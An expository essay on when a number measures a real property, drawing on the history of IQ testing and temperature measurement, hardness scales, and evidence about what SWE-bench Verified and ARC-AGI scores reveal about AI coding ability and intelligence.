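Borsboom and colleagues' restriction on latent variables also applies to g, so a factor that describes differences between people need not describe a process within any one of them. In a 2004 manifesto, the psychologist Peter Molenaar used ergodicity, a condition borrowed from physics, to work out when it would. Results from many people at one moment apply to one person at many moments only if the same statistical model holds for everyone and each person's averages and correlations stay constant over time. The first requirement fails when people differ in how their abilities interact, and the second fails when they are learning or growing up.

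Typing is a common example. People who type faster than others make fewer errors, because they have had more practice, but each person makes more errors when typing faster than usual. Nobody could infer one of these relations from the other.

The same can happen with a general factor. If ten tests correlate at 0.5 across people, the first component explains 55% of the variance between people. But if each person took the tests every day for a year, and their good and bad days on one test were unrelated to those on another, each person's daily scores would show no general factor. One person could still have a higher g than another, but "she solved it because of her g" would not describe anything that happened in her head. To support that explanation, researchers would have to study how her own performance varies or what happens when they change something.

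### The Flynn effect

Test publishers periodically give a revised test to a new sample and set that sample's average at 100. The New Zealand researcher James Flynn noticed that people who took both an old and a new test usually did better on the old one, because the earlier sample had set a lower standard. In 1984 he calculated that white Americans had gained 13.8 IQ points between 1932 and 1978. In 1987 he reported gains in fourteen countries, including about 20 points in thirty years among Dutch conscripts.

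An IQ score therefore depends on when the test's norms were set. A performance that earned 100 in 1978 would have earned about 114 by the norms of 1932. American courts have had to deal with this since 2002, when the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. Many states looked for a score of around 70, and lawyers have argued over whether to lower a score from an outdated test.

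The gains are unlikely to be entirely gains in intelligence, since they would put the average American of 1932 at about 86 by 1978 standards and the average Dutch conscript of 1952 at about 80 by 1982 standards. Flynn concluded in 1987 that the tests measured a kind of abstract problem-solving with only a weak link to intelligence. The gains were also uneven. Between 1947 and 2002, scores on the main American test for children rose by about 24 points for explaining how two things are alike, but by only two or three for arithmetic.

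Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) asked whether a rise in the common factors could explain such gains. If so, two people from different generations with the same level on those factors should have the same expected score on each part of the test. This condition failed in five data sets, so at least some of the gain came from changes in how particular tests worked for different generations. People may have become more used to sorting things into abstract categories, or to taking tests. Other researchers have proposed better nutrition, longer schooling and smaller families, but no single explanation is generally accepted.

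The trend has since reversed in some countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) studied Norwegian conscripts and found that scores rose for men born up to about 1975 and fell for those born later. They found the same pattern when they compared brothers, so it can't be explained by changes in which families were having children. Something in the men's environment must have changed, but the scores don't show what it was or which abilities it affected.

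## Temperature: a single number that came to be accepted as a real property

Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a property of people. Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature, and they solved it well enough that hardly anyone now objects to saying that a room is at 20°C. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

People could always tell hot from cold by touch, though not reliably. *Temperature in and out of equilibrium* (2017) gives the example of metal feeling colder than wood at the same temperature. This happens because the sensation also depends on how fast heat leaves the skin. A thermometer, in which a liquid expands up a glass tube, gives more consistent readings. Its maker marks the liquid's level at two fixed points, such as melting ice and boiling water, and divides the distance between them into 100 equal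 parts.

### The circularity problem

Thermometers made from different liquids agree at 0 and 100, because their makers marked them that way, but they disagree in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, gives these readings:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Equal divisions are correct only if the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree, and that is true of at most one of these three liquids. Finding out which one, if any, would require warming each liquid in equal steps of temperature, and measuring those steps requires a thermometer already known to be accurate.

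Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws). Scientists want to measure a quantity X that they can't observe, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the height of a mercury column. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y). To test the law they would have to compare values of X with values of Y, but their only values of X come from the law.

They could rule out water anyway. It contracts as it warms from 0 to about 4°C, so one level in the tube can stand for two temperatures. Mercury and alcohol have no such obvious fault.

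According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Ernst Mach held in 1896 that temperature intervals are neither equal nor unequal until people agree on a standard fluid. An operationalist would treat mercury temperature and alcohol temperature as two different quantities. Realists object that scientists would then have no reason to talk about measurement error or try to reduce it. The entry also notes that scientists chose their standards on experimental grounds and replaced a standard when they found a better one.

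### Making the boiling point fixed

The fixed points took a long time to establish. Robert Boyle proposed the freezing point of aniseed oil and Edmond Halley the temperature of a deep pit, according to the 1842 Encyclopaedia Britannica, but neither idea lasted. Boiling water was more convenient, but its temperature turned out to vary. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a thermometer from the 1750s on which water "begins to boyle" at about 204°F and "boyles vehemently" at 212°F. Its maker was a professional who supplied instruments to George III.

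In 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee on the problem, chaired by the chemist Henry Cavendish. Its members knew that the boiling point depends on air pressure, but pressure didn't explain all the variation. One member, the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc, had earlier spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C before it exploded into steam. In the 1810s the French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at 100°C in a metal one. Chang repeated several of these experiments and found differences of about 3°C between vessels, and temperatures of 108 to 109°C in water without dissolved air.

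Thermometers whose makers had assumed that water boils at 100°C can still detect a twelve-degree departure from that temperature, because the makers had calibrated them under ordinary conditions, where the boiling point varies by only a few degrees.

The committee's main recommendation was to put the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. Cavendish believed that steam at a given pressure always has the same temperature, however hot the water beneath it. De Luc doubted the reasoning but accepted the results. The University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?*, another of Chang's pages, describes how François Marcet confirmed these results in 1842. Even when the water was above 105°C, the steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C.

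Around 1880 the meteorologist John Aitken found that steam can cool below the steam point without condensing if the air contains too little dust. Chang infers that the steam point had seemed fixed partly because ordinary air is dusty, a condition nobody had known to specify. He writes that when nature doesn't supply good fixed points, people must manufacture them. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, warns that this doesn't make the boiling point a convention, because scientists had learned which vessels, pressures and procedures would make it stable.

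### De Luc's mixtures

De Luc also looked for a way to check a thermometer between its fixed points. If someone mixes equal weights of water at 0°C and 100°C without losing any heat, he reasoned, the mixture must be at 50°C, whatever a thermometer reads. For a weight m₁ at temperature t₁ and a weight m₂ at t₂, the mixture should be at

t = (m₁t₁ + m₂t₂)/(m₁ + m₂)

De Luc used a scale on which water boils at 80. In a mixture with a calculated temperature of 40, his thermometers read 38.6 with mercury, 37.8 with olive oil, 37.0 with thyme oil, 33.7 with alcohol and 19.2 with water. He concluded that mercury was the best liquid for thermometers.

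De Luc's formula replaced an assumption about mercury with the assumption that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. Nobody could check this without a trustworthy thermometer. De Luc's critics disagreed even about the direction of the error. René-Just Haüy argued in 1803 that the mixtures were really cooler than De Luc had calculated, and John Dalton argued in 1808 that they were warmer. If the mixtures had been three degrees cooler than calculated, the thyme oil thermometer would have been the accurate one.

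### Regnault's comparability requirement

By then many physicists preferred gas thermometers, because Gay-Lussac and Dalton had found in 1802 that all gases expand by about the same fraction for the same warming. That doesn't show that the expansion is even, since all gases could be uneven in the same way. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to prove that it was even from the theory that heat is a fluid, called caloric. If ρ is a gas's density and c the free caloric in each molecule, his theory gave the pressure and temperature as

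P = K₁ρ²c² and T = K₂ρc²

where K₁ and K₂ are constants. Dividing one by the other gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. At constant pressure, therefore, a gas's volume is proportional to its temperature. This is very nearly true of real gases, but caloric doesn't exist.

The French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault wanted a test that didn't rely on any theory of heat. He reasoned that if one type of thermometer gives the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Chang calls this requirement comparability. Regnault applied it to mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass, and his results of 1847 include these readings in °C:

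| Glass of the mercury thermometer | Air thermometer at 100 | at 150 | at 250 | at 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | 100.00 | 150.40 | 253.00 | 360.50 |
| Ordinary | 100.00 | 149.80 | 250.05 | 354.00 |
| Green | 100.00 | 150.30 | 251.85 | – |
| Swedish | 100.00 | 150.15 | 251.44 | – |

Glass also expands when heated, by an amount that depends on its composition, so the height of the column depends on the glass as well as the mercury. Two mercury thermometers that agreed exactly at 100°C differed by 6.5 degrees at the top of the range.

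Regnault then compared two air thermometers, one with about three quarters of the other's air pressure. At the highest temperature they read 339.68 and 339.39, and the gap was never larger. A thermometer filled with another gas, listed as sulphuric acid in Chang's table, differed from the air thermometer by almost three degrees at 320°C. Gases were not all interchangeable, and he decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

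The requirement rests on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation. He thinks neither logic nor experience can prove this principle, but that we can't accept anything that violates it as real. A type of thermometer that fails the comparability test is therefore disqualified, but one that passes could still be wrong, because every air thermometer would share the same error if air expanded unevenly. Two types could also both pass and still disagree with each other. In the terms of psychological testing, Regnault had shown reliability under varied conditions but not yet validity.

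His air thermometer even contained a mercury thermometer, which he used to measure the temperature of the air in its connecting tubes. Chang argues that this was acceptable because the tubes held little air, and because mercury and air thermometers agree closely at moderate temperatures.

### Kelvin's absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. According to *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (2018), this is what he meant by "absolute", and the idea did not originally involve a zero point. He proposed his first version in 1848, using Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, and later revised it based on James Joule's work on energy.

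A heat engine takes in heat Q₁ from a hot body, turns some of it into work and passes the rest, Q₂, to a cold body. A reversible engine can also run backwards, using work to move heat from the cold body to the hot one. Suppose that one reversible engine turned more of its heat into work than another. The better engine could then drive the worse one backwards, and together they would produce work while drawing heat only from the cold body. Since that never happens, all reversible engines working between the same two temperatures must be equally efficient, whether they contain steam, air or alcohol. Kelvin could therefore define the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heats:

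T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

On this scale water boils at about 373 and freezes at about 273. For every 373 units of heat that a reversible engine takes in at the boiling point, it gives up 273 at the freezing point and turns the other 100, or 27%, into work. Ratios of temperatures are meaningful here, unlike in Celsius, where the zero is arbitrary. An object at 60°C is only about 10% hotter than one at 30°C (333 against 303), not twice as hot.

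Nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine, so Kelvin still had to connect his definition to a usable thermometer. A gas that obeyed the simple gas law exactly would have worked, but real gases depart from that law, and he needed to know by how much. He and Joule forced gases through a porous plug, which would leave the temperature of such an ideal gas unchanged. Air cooled slightly, and they could use the amount of cooling to estimate the error of an air thermometer. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, an early paper on the instrument, credits them with establishing that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with Kelvin's scale for practical purposes.

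Joule and Kelvin measured this cooling with ordinary thermometers, so they were correcting an imperfect standard with measurements that relied on it. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. Scientists start from an inherited standard, use it to develop better theories and instruments, then use those to correct the standard. The argument is still circular in a sense, but each round can expose errors in the one before. The current definition of the kelvin, the unit of absolute temperature, fixes the value of a constant of nature and doesn't depend on any particular substance.

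### Hardness

Engineers also put numbers on hardness in several ways. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which, so a one-point difference has no fixed size. In indentation tests, a machine presses a ball, cone or pyramid into the surface. A Brinell or Vickers number is calculated from the load and the area of the dent, and a Rockwell number from the dent's depth. In a Leeb test, an instrument fires a small body at the surface and measures how fast it bounces back.

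A single property can be measured on several scales. Multiplying a Celsius temperature by 9/5 and adding 32 gives the Fahrenheit temperature, whatever the material. No single formula converts between hardness scales for all materials. *Standard Hardness Conversion Tables for Metals* (ASTM International, 2019) has separate tables for cartridge brass, copper, wrought aluminium and several kinds of steel, and each is valid only for the materials it names. ASTM explains that the tests don't all measure the same combination of properties. It calls the conversions approximate, gives no confidence limits for their errors and recommends that engineers avoid converting test data where they can.

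For this reason engineers report the method with the number, as in "60 HRC" for 60 on Rockwell's C scale. Deakin University's *Hardness testing* advises readers to interpret a hardness value in relation to the shape of the indenter, the load and how long the load was applied. Within one type of metal, the number still helps to predict strength and resistance to wear, and a factory can use it to notice that a batch has changed. But *Properties of Metals*, a training handbook, cautions that two batches with the same hardness may not be alike.

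### Four tests for reading a number as a property

The two cases suggest four tests. The first is whether independent instruments agree. In the nineteenth century Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which produces a voltage when its two ends are at different temperatures. All gave about −40°C. This is stronger evidence than Regnault's, because instruments that work in different ways are less likely to share an error.

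Agreement among other methods can also discredit an instrument. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. Chang argues that the methods Wedgwood's critics used were individually no better established than Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another.

The instruments have to give the same values, so a high correlation between them is not enough. In the table of liquids above, the alcohol thermometer's readings correlate with the mercury thermometer's at more than 0.99. The water thermometer's readings correlate with mercury's at 0.96, although water reads 26 when mercury reads 50. The evidence that g is the same across test batteries consists of correlations, so it meets only a weaker version of this requirement.

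The second test is whether people know how to correct for conditions that can change the measurement. Water boils about one degree lower for every 300 metres of altitude, but a physicist who knows the air pressure can calculate the difference and still calibrate a thermometer. Engineers mostly hold the conditions of a hardness test fixed, because they have no general way to correct for a change of indenter or method.

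Third, a theory should explain why the instrument works, and it needs support from outside the measurement. Laplace derived the right gas law from a fluid that doesn't exist, so justifying the instrument isn't enough. Thermodynamics explained engines and the conversion of work into heat as well as thermometers. Materials scientists can also explain the results of hardness tests, but their explanation involves several properties, which counts against treating hardness as a single one. A dent depends on how easily the metal yields and how much it strengthens as it deforms, while a rebound depends more on the metal's elasticity.

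The fourth test is whether the quantity appears in laws about things other than its own measurement. For an ideal gas, PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the absolute temperature. Someone can therefore measure T with a mercury thermometer and predict the pressure in a sealed tank of air. The same T determines the maximum efficiency of a heat engine and how strongly a hot object radiates. Hardness increases roughly linearly with the tensile strength of metals, but often only over a limited range and for one shape of indenter.

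Temperature didn't pass all four tests at once. In 1847 Regnault could show that air thermometers agreed with one another and could correct the steam point for pressure, but he had no sound theory of why air should expand evenly, so a critic could reasonably have withheld judgement. Temperature later passed the remaining tests, but passing them doesn't guarantee an exact value. The philosopher Paul Teller argued in 2018 that physical quantities have definite values only under idealisations. Anyone who refers to "the temperature of the room", for instance, assumes that the air by the window is as warm as the air by the radiator.

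## SWE-bench Verified and coding ability

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 to test how well AI models fix bugs in real software. AI companies soon began quoting their scores on it when they launched new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to stop too. By then several groups had measured how much the score depends on things other than the model, so there is unusually good evidence about what a score of 80% indicates about coding ability.

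### The tasks

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Someone who finds a fault in a project reports it as an "issue". A programmer with a fix submits it as a "pull request", and if the project's maintainers approve it, they merge it into the main code. Each task gives a model the text of an old issue and the project's code from before the fix. The model edits the code, and its edits are called a patch.

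Two groups of tests, which the model never sees, determine whether its patch is correct. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the issue. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. A model resolves a task only if its patch passes every test in both groups, and its score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

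Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some of its tasks were close to impossible. In one task, the issue reported that a code library ignored one of its own settings. The hidden test passed only if the patch displayed an exact warning message, which the maintainers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't read.

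OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the original tasks. Each task got ratings from three developers, on a scale from 0 to 3, for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 or flagged another major problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. It then chose the set of 500 from the rest, keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could.

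OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified. The new set contained a larger share of easy tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. At least part of the increase therefore came from removing unfair tasks.

### How the score came to stand for coding ability

The score became a "standard metric" in announcements of new models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also used it as one sign of how well a model could act on its own, as part of the Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. By the end of 2025 the leading scores were close together. The blog post *State of Benchmarks* gives 80.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 80.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 78.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

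The issues in SWE-bench Verified are real, but they are a narrow selection, so a model that scores 80% may not be able to fix 80% of the faults in real software. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports time estimates from the developers who checked the tasks. They estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Only three tasks would take more than four hours. These estimates may be too low, since engineers who tried four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

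Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. About 87% are bug fixes, whereas professional programmers also design new features and reorganise old code. Brand and Denain concluded that a very high score would be strong evidence that models can independently fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects. This ability is useful but much narrower than "coding".

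### Changing the test while keeping the model

Evaluators can run the same model in different harnesses, just as Regnault compared mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass. On this benchmark, the harness determines how a model can search, edit and run the code, and whether it gets more than one attempt. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness alone shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* has newer results for a related benchmark.

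| Model | Benchmark | Effect of changing the harness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | SWE-bench Lite (an easier subset) | 2.7% to 28.3% | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | SWE-bench Verified | 33% to 57.6% | Brand and Denain |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 62.3% to 70.2% | Brand and Denain |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | up to 15 points | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | up to 11 points | Epoch AI |
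| Claude Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.5% to 83.8% | Snorkel AI |

Some of the low scores reflect a poor match between model and harness. Brand and Denain found that some models often couldn't operate their tools, and that developers tune their models for some harnesses more than others. Epoch AI thinks that harnesses matter most for weaker models, which would fit the small difference for Claude Fable 5, although that result comes from another benchmark. Epoch AI recommends using one standard harness to compare models. It recommends commercial products, such as Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, for finding out how much the best models can do, so one model can have two legitimate scores.

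Published scores can also change when an evaluator improves its own methods. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly after Epoch upgraded its harness, test environment and limits on text length in February 2026. Companies haven't always run the same tasks either. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 for GPT-5 because of technical problems, and Anthropic left out 11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These omissions probably matter little, since Epoch leaves out 16 tasks and calculated that doing so would change one model's score by only 0.1 points.

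Which company runs the model can matter more. Many companies rent out access to the same open models, and Epoch AI compared these providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. GLM-4.6 got about 80% right with some providers and less than 40% with others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Much of this gap came from refused requests and answers that broke off early. Epoch AI counted these as wrong in the experiment but normally fixes them before it publishes a score, so a careful evaluator wouldn't report a gap of 40 points. Other faults are harder to notice. With one provider, the instruction for how long to reason never reached the model, so the low, medium and high settings all gave the same result.

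Epoch AI also varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one model on GPQA-Diamond, and the model's scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much, although The Decoder reported the range as an effect of the settings. Multiple-choice tests seem much less sensitive to such choices than tests in which a model operates a computer.

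One reason is that a model operating a computer can run out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied the computing resources in six steps, from the recommended amount to no limit. The score rose by 6 points over that range.

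Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount reduced crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources were helping the model solve tasks it otherwise couldn't. In one statistics task, some models start by installing several large software packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others avoid the problem by doing the calculation with Python's built-in tools. The memory limit can therefore affect the models' ranking as well as their scores.

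On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. It advises readers to be sceptical of gaps below 3 points unless the test set-ups are known to match. Scores also vary by chance. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. With nothing changed, scores from single runs of the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The 0.9-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 is smaller than any of these effects, so it is no evidence that either is better at coding.

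### Faulty tests and leaked answers

By early 2026 the best score had risen by only 6 points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks. It chose 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

Most of the faulty tasks (35.5% of all audited tasks) had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct patches over details that weren't in the issue. One set of tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", so a patch that solved the problem but gave the function another name failed immediately. Another 18.8% of audited tasks had tests for behavior that wasn't described in the issue. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three issues together, and the task described only one of them but tested all three.

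The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 often failed. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were faulty. In both cases, experts who looked more closely found faults that the careful filtering of 2024 had missed.

If nobody could solve those 82 tasks fairly, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Yet Ofir Press, one of the benchmark's creators, wrote on Hacker News that an Anthropic model had reached 93.9%. A model with that score must have passed at least about 50 of the faulty tasks. Either models can overcome many of the faults by guessing correctly what the tests require, or they had information that wasn't in the task.

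OpenAI found signs of the second. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these required a setting called "edit_only", which the issue didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three other models for memorized details of every task, with up to 15 turns of questioning. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the issue. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

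This shows that all three models had seen some of the answers in training, but not how many points this added to their scores, and OpenAI gave no estimate. Gulliksen's distinction between two kinds of coaching applies here. A model that has read a great deal of Django code may really be better at fixing Django, but one that has memorised a particular patch has learned nothing it can use elsewhere. A competitor was slightly ahead on the benchmark when OpenAI judged it, although OpenAI published examples of the leaked answers for others to examine.

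OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark released by Scale AI. It has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew this recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken.

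Some of these faults raise scores. The engineers most often blamed tests that checked too little in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and an incomplete patch can pass such tests. Other faults lower scores by rejecting good patches, as on SWE-bench Verified. The two kinds partly cancel out in the overall percentage, so a plausible score isn't evidence that the individual grades are right.

### Would the maintainers accept the patches?

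A patch can pass the tests and still be unfit to use. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with maintainers' judgement. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches and say whether they would merge them. Five models, the most recent of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the patches for 95 tasks, and nearly all the patches had passed the tests.

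METR also included 47 of the original human patches without telling the reviewers which were which. Maintainers had originally merged all 47, but the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Merge rates were on average 35 percentage points below the benchmark scores before this correction and 24 points below after it, with a standard error of 2.7 points on the corrected gap. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

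The reviewers' reasons for rejecting patches ranged from poor style to breaking other code or not fixing the issue. The tests should have caught the last two problems. Complaints about style are less serious, and METR thinks better prompts could prevent many of them. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR claims only that the benchmark score overstates how useful the models are without further help, not that they are incapable of writing acceptable patches.

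The maintainers were an imperfect standard, since they rejected almost a third of patches that their own projects had accepted. They also worked without their usual automatic checks. But METR told them to overlook missing tests in the patches, which favoured the models, and the gap appeared in all three projects.

METR found little sign of the opposite error, in which tests reject valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks may be because OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model often failed, and because METR's sample was very small.

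METR had an earlier reason to doubt that models with high scores were useful assistants. In the first half of 2025, when the best models resolved about half of the benchmark's problems, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 20% longer with AI tools than without them. That result is probably out of date. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools but considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI.

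### Code written and software released

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to study how AI tools affect actual work. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with another who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

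Developers who adopted the whole range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits, which are saved bundles of related changes. They worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more software. The 180% and 30% figures aren't quite comparable, because the researchers didn't estimate how agents that work alone affect releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that such agents can't release software directly. Without them, the increase in commits is 140%, still far more than 30%. The researchers also found more new apps than before in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months.

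Developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so some of the increase could come from people who adopted them just as they were getting busier. To check this, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, so this timing is unlikely to explain most of the increase. The data leave out software that companies use internally, and the researchers could judge quality only indirectly.

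Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference between code and releases mostly to human bottlenecks. If people still have to review, test and polish everything, faster coding only moves the delay to those steps. Even a perfect measure of coding ability would then fail to predict how much software gets released, because releasing software takes more than coding. The finding therefore doesn't imply that SWE-bench Verified measures coding ability badly, but it is evidence against treating a rise in the score as a forecast of a similar rise in output.

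### Progress and level

Defenders of the benchmark can accept all of these errors and still argue that it has tracked real progress. In August 2024, GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the tasks with the best harness OpenAI tried. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 80.9%. That gain of almost 48 points is nearly twice the largest harness effect in the table for this benchmark (about 25 points, for DeepSeek R1-0528) and eight times the largest difference between repeated runs.

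The maintainers' reviews also support this argument. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed on 51. The maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's patches, but on many tasks where the earlier model had failed the tests, Opus 4 fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. Merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but METR calls this weak evidence. When it counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

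The merge study can't rule out that newer models have simply memorised more of the answers, because a maintainer would also accept a memorised human patch. The field data are more helpful, since a model can't memorise code that doesn't exist yet. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits was roughly steady for months and then rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Developers who used an autocomplete tool in 2022, when its underlying model stayed the same, showed no such rise. Commits measure only quantity, and Claude Code itself may have improved in the same months, but better models probably account for at least some of the rise.

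The claim about progress is therefore well supported from August 2024 to the end of 2025, but much weaker over shorter periods. The 6-point rise in the six months before OpenAI's audit is no larger than the difference Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs of an unchanged system. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but still lists it among the 59 behind Epoch AI's composite index of AI capabilities.

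A benchmark with a constant error can still show that models have improved, but it can't show how capable any one model is unless the size of the error is known. To say that Claude Opus 4.5 can fix 81% of software faults, one would have to know the total error in its score, and nobody has measured that. Narrow tests and a badly matched harness make the score too low, while memorised answers and undemanding tests make it too high. The 81% also refers only to a set of mostly small faults in 12 Python projects, where hidden tests were used to check the fixes.

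Even an accurate score would leave out differences that matter to users. In METR's sample of 95 tasks, 60 patches by Claude Opus 4, 61 by GPT-5 and 63 by Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests. The three models' scores were almost equal, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially worse.

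## ARC-AGI and general intelligence

SWE-bench Verified is a set of bug fixes that people came to read as a measure of coding ability. For the ARC-AGI benchmarks, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, first defined intelligence and then designed puzzles to measure it. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, loosely a system that can learn or do whatever people can. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, runs the tests and has released three versions.

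### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. A chess program can beat every human player without being able to learn draughts. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weighting terms, his formula for a single task comes down to

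generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is an average of this over many tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. If one needs 20 units of practice and the other 50, the first is twice as intelligent by this measure (1/30 against 1/60).

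Chollet expressed these quantities in terms of the shortest computer program that could produce a given solution. No general procedure can find the length of that program, so nobody can calculate the formula for a real system. The puzzles are meant to hold the formula's terms roughly constant instead. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might make objects fall as if by gravity, or delete everything except the largest shape. The test-taker has to apply it to a new grid. Because each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, test-takers have little chance to practise. The puzzles also draw only on "core knowledge", such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist.

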